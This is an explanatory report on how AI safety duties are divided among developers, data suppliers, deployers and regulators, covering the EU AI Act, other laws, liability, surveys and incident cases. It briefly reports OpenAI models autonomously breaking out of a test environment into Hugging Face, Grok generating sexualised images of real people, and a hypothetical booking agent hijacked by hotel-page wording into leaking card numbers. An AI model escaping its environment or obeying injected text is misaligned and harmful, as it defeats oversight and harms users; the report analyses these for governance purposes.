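If the supermarket used an ordinary office chatbot to rank job applicants, it would change the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, even though it had built nothing. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* requires the original provider to help in such cases by handing over enough documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing.

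But the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable for a small company that cannot support every use its customers invent. However, if every chatbot supplier includes this prohibition in its terms, a deployer that ignores it will have all of the duties without much of the information needed to fulfil them.

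Article 25 also requires product makers to have a written agreement with each supplier of models, tools and services about the information and help it will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The article does not name data and cloud companies, but many of them probably count, because Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, an online copy of the Act's explanatory text, mentions suppliers who help with training, retraining and testing.

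Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, doubts that a product maker can reach all of these suppliers. In our example, the software company might build its tool on another firm's AI system that uses OpenAI's model, and have no contract with OpenAI. Agents make this harder, because an agent that looks up applicants may choose a search engine while it is working, so the search company does not know that its service is part of a high-risk system. That service is probably free but not open-source, so the exemption does not clearly apply.

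Schnurr proposes that suppliers share information with the firms they already have contracts with. OpenAI would inform the firm that built the AI system, which would inform the product maker. Suppliers with no direct contract concerning the high-risk system would owe the product maker nothing under Article 25. They could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that had knowingly accepted such a use. Product makers could ask only for what they needed to meet a particular duty, and could ask for more when the supplier's component had more influence on the system's risks. Suppliers could send their most sensitive information, such as details of security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead.

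This would be more practical than asking a small product maker to track down every supplier, but information can be lost at each handover. If three companies in a row each pass on 80% of the important information, only about half of it arrives. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with training data. When organisations share a dataset without adequate notes, or one of them changes its format, others can misunderstand the dataset's limits.

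Schnurr's proposal would also suit large suppliers, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the series in which it appeared, though Schnurr is responsible for the paper's views. The practical difficulty is real, but a rule that excuses distant suppliers needs another way to pass warnings from one end of the chain to the other, such as a public notice of known faults for each model version. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, but not sensitive test results.

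### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after companies' duties began. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the office can fine a company for refusing a request for information. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

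According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It has also opened a channel through which product makers can report developers that fail in their duties. This could be useful for defence in depth, since a product maker may be the first to notice that a model does not behave as documented.

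In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into the hosting platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Act may not have required anything more. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, and it excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

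In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers needed to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or "even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could quickly remove a closed model from the European market, but it would not retrieve copies of an open-weight model.

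The office may not have enough people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, except those built by the same company as the underlying model. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

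### Laws and standards beyond the AI Act

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, puts its duties almost entirely on developers. It applies to those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

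Under SB 53, large developers still write their own frameworks, so the law mostly makes their voluntary promises enforceable. A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is small for companies of this size.

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers companies that develop AI and companies that use it to offer products or services. Both must tell users when a service relies on generative AI. For "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, companies must manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records. Operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also assess risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government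 promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

A Chinese national standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework is guidance rather than law, though China has binding rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. It gives separate advice to people who develop models and to those who build, run or use applications, whereas the EU and California place almost no requirements on users.

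The US standards institute, NIST, published a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for developers. It recommends that they estimate how someone might misuse a planned model, protect the weights from theft, and release the model only when they have the risk under control. The second draft gives more attention than the first to the rest of the supply chain, including cloud companies and hosting platforms.

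A security standard from ETSI, a European standards body, comes closest to naming every actor who handles an AI system. Its 13 principles, first published in 2025, assign tasks to developers, to system operators (roughly, deployers) and to "data custodians", who control access to data and protect its integrity. End-users appear mainly as people the others must inform and support. The standard could help against poisoned training data because it makes someone responsible for the data, but it covers only cybersecurity, not other risks such as a model helping a novice make a weapon.

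### Who has which duty

The table shows binding duties under the EU, Californian and South Korean laws. It leaves out voluntary texts, liability, and the separate rules on chips and DNA. "2027" means December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Actor | Reduce risks | Inform others | Monitor and report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | **Empty** | EU: agreement with the maker of a high-risk system, if covered (2027) | **Empty** |
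| Infrastructure provider | **Empty** | EU: same as data provider (2027) | **Empty** |
| Developer | EU: models with systemic risk; California and South Korea: largest models | EU: documentation for product makers; California: public reports | EU: models with systemic risk; California and South Korea: largest models |
| Downstream developer | **Empty** unless the change is very large | **Empty** unless the change is very large | **Empty** unless the change is very large |
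| Product maker | EU: high-risk systems (2027); South Korea: high-impact uses | EU: notice that a chatbot is AI; instructions for deployers (2027) | EU: high-risk systems (2027) |
| Deployer | EU: human oversight of high-risk systems (2027) | EU: deepfake labels; notice to workers and people affected (2027) | EU: logs, reports and suspension of dangerous systems (2027) |
| Private user | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |

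Some empty cells are reasonable. A teenager using AI for homework shouldn't have to write a risk assessment, and a person who uses AI to commit fraud already breaks the criminal law. The empty cells for data providers are harder to justify, given the evidence for filtering hazardous data. The AI Act requires developers to respect copyright holders' objections to having their work used as training data, but it does not require an archive of dangerous virus data to withhold it.

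The table's weakest row is the downstream developer's, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a safeguard that the original developer had a legal duty to build. The voluntary texts fill some of the gaps. ETSI defines a role for data custodians, and NIST's guidance covers hosting platforms. But companies that are careless about safety are the least likely to follow voluntary advice.

### How liability and contracts shift the burden

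Liability law determines who pays after an accident, which gives companies a reason to prevent accidents even where no regulation specifies how. The revised EU Product Liability Directive extends the EU's rules on defective products to software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

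If an app built on a general-purpose model gives a diabetic the wrong dose of insulin, the patient can claim compensation from the company that made the app, and also from the model's developer if the model was a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable for the modified version. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Under nuclear law, by contrast, every claim goes to the plant's operator.

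The directive also makes claims about complicated technology easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A company cannot escape liability for a fault that appeared after the sale if the cause was an update it controlled, or its failure to supply a necessary security update. This gives companies a financial reason to keep safeguards current. It is less clear when a general-purpose model counts as defective, because developers warn that their models make mistakes. Courts will have to decide whether that warning is enough when the developer knows that people use the model for medical advice.

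The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. An applicant unfairly rejected by the supermarket's tool would have to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims about AI easier where someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

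A contract cannot take away an injured person's rights under the directive, but companies can use one to decide which of them ultimately pays. A large developer can offer standard terms that limit what it will repay, while a hospital or bank may insist that its supplier accept full responsibility. The product maker between them may then owe its customer more than it can recover from the developer. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* uses the phrase "squeezed middle" when discussing this problem. Such a company has a strong reason to be careful but may lack the necessary access to the model.

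The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of high-risk systems. Good terms could require a developer to warn customers before it changes a safeguard and to tell them which version of its AI model they are using. The terms would most help small companies, which cannot negotiate with a large developer on their own.

### Who should bear the main duty?

One argument for putting the main duty on developers is that they know the model and control it. A developer can test for dangers that a deployer such as a supermarket has never heard of, and one fix can protect every product built on the model. For example, OpenAI fixed the weak refusals that SecureBio had found in GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it. Thousands of deployers could not have done that separately, and many would not have known there was anything to test. California has largely taken this approach.

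Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The text may be identical to that of an honest marketing email, and the attacker can add the link afterwards. A model given only the request for a persuasive message cannot distinguish the two, and one that refused both would be useless for honest work. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely mainly on defences such as the email service's scan of the link.

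Their argument is strong for fraud, biased hiring and bad medical advice, where the harm depends on a setting that the deployer knows best. It is weaker for detailed instructions for a biological weapon, which are dangerous in nearly any setting except a few laboratories that the developer can vet. Some systems also have no separate deployer. Someone who asks ChatGPT for such instructions deals directly with OpenAI, and leaving the problem to outside defences would mean relying on DNA suppliers, some of whom do not screen their orders.

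Deployers can also misunderstand their role. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a consultant who helps companies prepare for the Act, describes clients who see compliance as "the vendor's job". These clients may not be typical, since companies that hire a consultant probably know they need help. Still, a law that gave deployers the main duty would have to ensure they had the information and staff to carry it out.

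Sharing the duty seems to avoid both problems, and it matches how knowledge and control are spread along the chain. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told 高 that a single, clear line of responsibility is hard to draw for AI, so developers, governments and the organisations that apply the technology must all take part. But when the duty is shared, the developer may rely on the product maker's filter while the product maker relies on the model's refusals. To prevent such mutual reliance, the nuclear experts of INSAG gave the operator prime responsibility.

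Shared responsibility works better if each task has a named owner and no company can use another's safeguard as an excuse for dropping its own. Developers should be mainly responsible for dangers that are much the same in every product, such as help with weapons, and for telling others about a model's weaknesses. Product makers and deployers should be mainly responsible for harms that depend on the setting. For each system in use, one of these parties should also be responsible for checking that the layers work together and finding out who will act when they do not. The EU's product liability rules support this arrangement better than strictly dividing blame would, because a company that leaves the work to its partners may still have to pay the injured person in full.

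## Surveys and incident reports on coordination between actors

Companies can divide their duties sensibly and still fail to tell each other what they know. The evidence comes from surveys of experts, studies of what developers publish, and accounts of particular failures. It is weaker than the experimental evidence on filters and classifiers, because nobody has compared companies that coordinate well with similar companies that coordinate badly.

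### What experts would choose

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful discrimination. The table covers six of the eight measures the study recommends as priorities.

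| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work (lowest to highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70% to 86% |
| Audits of the model by outsiders before release | 62% to 87% |
| Outside assessment of how the company tests | 63% to 83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% to 75% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% |

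Most of these measures depend on sharing information outside the company, or at least outside the team that built the model. Many experts compared incident reporting to the systems used in aviation, and several wanted companies to report near-misses as well as actual harm. One warned that too many reports could overwhelm the recipients. Nearly two-thirds of the experts included outside audits among their ten preferred measures.

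The exact order of the survey's results means little. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, and 76 replied. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% (six people) of those who replied. Every expert also rated every risk, so most of the opinions on weapons came from people who specialise in something else. Several of the researchers who ran the survey work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI.

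A bigger limitation for questions of coordination is that respondents had to assume that every measure was a legal duty, that companies carried it out properly and that the regulator was capable. These assumptions exclude most of the ways reporting fails in practice. The survey also covered only measures for developers, so it can't show whether experts would rather focus on data providers, hosting platforms or deployers.

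### What developers publish and what deployers check

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored about 40 on average, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed many of the questions and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release.

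A deployer would especially want to know about that last subject, because failures in other customers' products are a good guide to what may go wrong in its own. But the index counts only public statements. A large bank may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, though a two-person company probably can't negotiate one.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which a group of university researchers published in February 2026, collected public information on 30 agents and asked their developers for corrections. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no testing by outsiders for 23. Developers or outsiders may have run tests without publishing the results, but a company thinking of buying one of these agents can't read them.

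There is less evidence about what deployers do with the information they get. In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that staff reviewed everything it produced before use. About as many said that staff checked a fifth of it or less. The survey relied on what managers believed about their own companies. Light checking may be reasonable, since a draft internal memo needs less attention than a reply to a patient.

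Surveys of this kind show that information is missing, but they can't show that this harmed anyone. Establishing harm requires tracing specific failures from one actor to the next.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released the dataset LAION-5B in 2022. It contained captions and links for 5.85 billion images on the public web, but not the images themselves. Developers downloaded the images and used them to train models, including early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

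In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries in the LAION-5B image dataset probably linked to images of child sexual abuse. Viewing such images is generally illegal, so Thiel relied largely on PhotoDNA, which reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the suspected cases. Thiel cautioned that these images would not necessarily have much effect on what a model could produce.

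LAION had some warning, because in 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues had found pornography and images of rape in one of its earlier datasets. LAION had run its own classifier for sexual content on the new dataset and advised against using the data for finished products. But it had not checked the links against the lists kept by child-protection organisations, which share them only with trusted partners because others could use them to find abuse images. The developers were in some ways better placed than LAION to run the check, because they had downloaded the pictures, and PhotoDNA cannot work from a link alone.

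LAION withdrew the dataset and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to clean it. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that matched the partners' lists, many of which probably no longer worked. These made up about one link in 2.6 million, too few for ordinary sampling to find. LAION also published what developers needed to remove the same entries from older copies, but it could not make them do so or correct models they had already trained.

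### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok often replied publicly with an edited picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

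Elon Musk, who controls both xAI and X, said he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, and that it refused illegal requests unless somebody manipulated it. His statement and the campaign group's count partly concern different things. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not establish how many of the people shown had consented, so its total is not a count of illegal images. But images can be abusive without nudity, and anyone on X could see the edited pictures.

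X and xAI had merged in March 2025, so one company was the developer, the deployer and the platform. It could have made the model refuse, switched off image editing, or removed the pictures from X. Campaigners had warned the company the previous August that its image tools would lead to this kind of abuse. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying users, and on 14 January it said that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other. It still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a later round, while rival chatbots refused.

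Apple and Google could have removed the X and Grok apps from their stores. Both companies' rules prohibit sexual content of this kind, and three US senators asked them on 9 January to enforce those rules, but the apps remained available. Apple and Google can't see what a chatbot produces in private, though much of the evidence in this case was public. Removing X would also have cut off many people who had never used Grok to edit a picture, which made the decision hard for companies that had not caused the problem.

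Regulators acted separately. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within two weeks of the first reports. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. The European Commission opened one on 26 January, more than two weeks after the end of the period that the campaign group studied.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Nearly everything known about the method comes from Binance's own report.

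The attack began in June with an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets. Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* that the engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords. By then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

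In September a supposed recruiter contacted a second engineer through a job-hunting site. After several interviews the engineer downloaded a coding exercise onto a work computer, and the exercise installed malware that the computer's security software did not detect. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers used this computer on 20 October to reach an internal AI tool, and through it took over two more employees' machines. One machine, belonging to the engineer from June, held a token that allowed its holder to deploy software. Nine days later the attackers used the token to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. The first withdrawals, from five wallets connected to the internet, took four minutes.

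Yi He, one of Binance's two chief executives, later said that the theft might be connected to overly broad permissions the company granted when it introduced internal AI tools, though the final technical cause was not yet settled (InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026)). Ori Segal, who runs a security company, gives AI a smaller role in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, arguing that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps required a model. These views are compatible, because an AI tool that can act on many employees' computers is dangerous in the same way as any other program with that power, and the remedy is to reduce what it can reach.

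Binance was the deployer and had the information and authority to do that. A developer's refusals or filters would probably have helped little, since the attackers seem to have exploited the tool's access rather than any forbidden knowledge in the model. The June infection had already shown that somebody was interested in Binance's wallet team. As far as the public account shows, Binance treated the infection as closed once it had replaced the machine. Four months later, the attackers returned to the same engineer. Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year, so its staff had many warnings to consider.

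After the theft, other companies provided the last layer of defence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, about 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI identified the thieves' wallets and asked other services to block them. InternetUA reports that the request also went to the operators of THORChain, a decentralised protocol that moves money between cryptocurrencies without asking for identification, but that the protocol continued to process the transactions. More than $600 million passed through it.

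### The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI

The fourth case is about what an employee may tell an outside assessor. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives two accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify the information or the policies.

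The researchers say that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says he was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

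It isn't clear from the public record who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and privacy may prevent it from explaining them. The researchers have described only what they were told. Under either account, OpenAI disagreed with people whose work included contact with outsiders about what those people could share. Whether the policy was unclear or the researchers ignored a clear one, other employees now have a reason to tell an assessor less than they are allowed to.

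### Information that stops partway

Of the possible weaknesses in coordination, the best supported is that information fails to pass along the chain. The transparency indexes show large gaps in what developers publish. In the LAION case, child-protection organisations had lists that would have exposed the problem, but neither the data provider nor the developers used them before release.

Better reporting between companies would have added little in the Grok case. One company ran the model, the product and the platform, campaigners had warned it, and the results appeared on its own website. Better reporting would not have helped with THORChain either, because its operators had already received the FBI's warning.

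Information sharing works best when the item is small, precise and easy to check, such as an image fingerprint or the address of a stolen wallet. Jailbreak descriptions are harder to share, because the details that help one developer patch its model also help people attack other models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much members have shared or whether it has prevented anything. xAI, whose safeguards had the worst reputation among the major American developers after January 2026, was not a Forum member when the agreement was made.

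Rival developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests they had run on one another's models. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated with misuse more readily than it had expected. The exercise shows that competitors can do this without giving away their secrets, but it involved only two companies, both of which volunteered.

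Employees may also withhold information from their own company. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a work computer. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. Binance instead ran a simulated attack on its staff after the theft, according to InternetUA, and gave serious warnings to the seven who failed, telling them they could lose their jobs if they failed again. The warnings may make people more careful about clicking, but they also give somebody who has just clicked a good reason not to tell the security team, which can't contain an infection it doesn't know about.

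### Leaving the work to another layer

It is harder to show that actors neglect their own safeguards because they count on somebody else's. Companies seldom explain why they did not act. The clearest example is LAION, which advised against using its data in finished products and so left further checks to whoever ignored that advice. Developers built products on the data without running the one check that would have found the abuse images. Apple and Google may likewise have expected X or the regulators to deal with Grok, but they may just as well have been reluctant to remove a very popular app.

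In a Canadian case, Coinkite, which makes a device for storing bitcoin, used AI tools to review its code. The tools missed a flaw in how two components interacted, and thieves took more than $100 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). This would be an example of misplaced reliance only if Coinkite did less checking of its own because it had the AI tools. The summary, which an AI system wrote, does not mention this. Human reviewers also miss flaws between components.

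The usual remedy is to make one party responsible for each check and have it show that the check took place. For a dataset, the provider could keep a dated record of the lists it compared the data with, so that a developer could see that nobody had used PhotoDNA. This seems sensible and takes little effort, but none of the surveys or cases tests it. The Grok case is also a reason not to expect too much from it, since everyone knew who was responsible for the model.

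### Incident reports without a common destination

Suppose a travel company finds that certain wording on a hotel's web page makes its AI booking agent send customers' card numbers to strangers. The company can tell the model's developer. Depending on where it operates, it may also have to tell a data-protection authority. Under various AI laws, reports about other failures go to other offices. A rival that uses a different model with the same weakness probably won't be told about the problem.

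Public databases fill part of the gap, but they mostly collect incidents that journalists have already covered. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to find and summarise such news. One of its pages, *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), describes Binance's systems blocking 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts. This is an example of a safeguard working, and it came five months before the theft. Counting the monitor's pages is therefore a poor way to tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous, though the monitor can still be useful for finding cases to investigate.

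It is easy to document that actors have no common place to send incident reports, but harder to establish whether this has caused much harm, because the evidence would consist of incidents that nobody connected.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) describes the most complete remedy, though only for threats to national security. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Under the proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a leading model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model cannot help a certain kind of attacker break into a power company. Any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed.

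Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the developer's records, and then require every relevant developer to fix the weakness. This last power matters most for coordination, because an incident at one company would lead to fixes at the others. Ortega bases each part of the proposal on existing American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and argues that the worst accidents in those fields are comparable to the worst that AI might cause.

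Defining incidents by the developer's own claims solves the problem of near-misses, but it also tempts developers to make claims so vague that hardly anything could weaken them. The agency would therefore need to reject bad cases before release. The scheme would have caught few of the failures described here. LAION's images and Grok's pictures were not threats to national security in Ortega's sense. The Binance theft involved a failure of the deployer's permissions, not of a claim about a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test environment, whereas Ortega's proposal concerns models already released to the public. He notes, however, that developers could also write such cases for internal use. He also suggests that users and downstream developers may need a way to report incidents, which would make the scheme much more useful.

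Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers report ordinary flaws on a standard form to a centre that passes the reports on to every developer affected. They also want developers to promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. Aviation offers some evidence that such promises encourage reporting. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year. The number of accidents these reports have prevented is much less certain, because aviation became safer for many reasons at once.

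### Many products on one supplier

The AI Agent Index found that nearly all the agents it covered depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Developers can also share a dependence further up the supply chain, as many did when they used the unchecked dataset LAION-5B. Shared dependence has had worse effects in ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and hospital appointments in many countries.

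Dependence on shared suppliers is well documented, but in AI the harm from it is still mostly a prediction. Sharing a supplier also has an advantage, since the supplier can repair a weakness for all its customers in a day.

A deployer can protect itself against an outage by keeping a second model ready or retaining staff who can do the work without AI. A second model is less effective against shared mistakes, because models from different companies tend to miss the same cases, as Yang found. A bank that switches from GPT to Claude, for example, may still miss the cases it missed before.

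### Who tests the whole, and the embedded assessors

Outside audits of models were among the most popular measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, but none of the 27 measures tested the finished product together with the deployer's staff, accounts and other software. The Binance attack went through all of these. Each may have passed its own inspection, so to find the weakness, someone would have had to check what a person with one infected laptop could reach through the AI tool.

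Regulators sometimes ask such questions after an accident. The News International's *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's financial regulator, which oversees the exchange's global operations, has begun a formal review of its governance, its outsourcing and how it stores customers' assets. The review is broad enough, but it began after the theft. The claim that nobody has the job of testing whole systems in advance is only partly right, because a financial company like Binance has a regulator with the power to ask. Many other deployers of AI have no such regulator, and the index of agents suggests that their suppliers rarely publish outside tests.

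Assessors embedded at developers are the newest attempt to provide this wider view. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

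OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The three dismissed researchers had urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, and it did so about five weeks later.

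An assessor inside the company can notice things that an outside tester would have no reason to ask about, such as a monitoring system that staff have quietly switched off. There is some indirect evidence that deeper access helps, since SecureBio discovered the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI let it test the model without its classifiers. But both embedding programmes are weeks old, and neither has a record of how many problems the assessors find or how often the company fixes them.

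The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's independence. Examiners work for the state, a bank cannot ask them to leave, and their agency can order changes. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. The inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at reactors after Three Mile Island are closer to the independent layer that the nuclear advisers' idea of institutional strength in depth requires. An assessor without legal powers relies mainly on being able to publish, so its value depends largely on the rules for redacting and delaying its reports. Stating in each report how much the company removed, and why, would be a useful safeguard.

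Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. After the dispute at OpenAI, a developer with embedded assessors could publish what its staff may tell assessors, make disclosure the default, and have someone other than the employee's manager decide doubtful cases. This would also protect the company's secrets, because employees would know in advance which ones to keep.

Even a very good assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI sees only the developer's part of the system and can't discover that a customer has connected the model to every engineer's laptop. The customer has to test that connection itself or pay somebody to do it, starting from the assumption that an attacker already controls one of those laptops.
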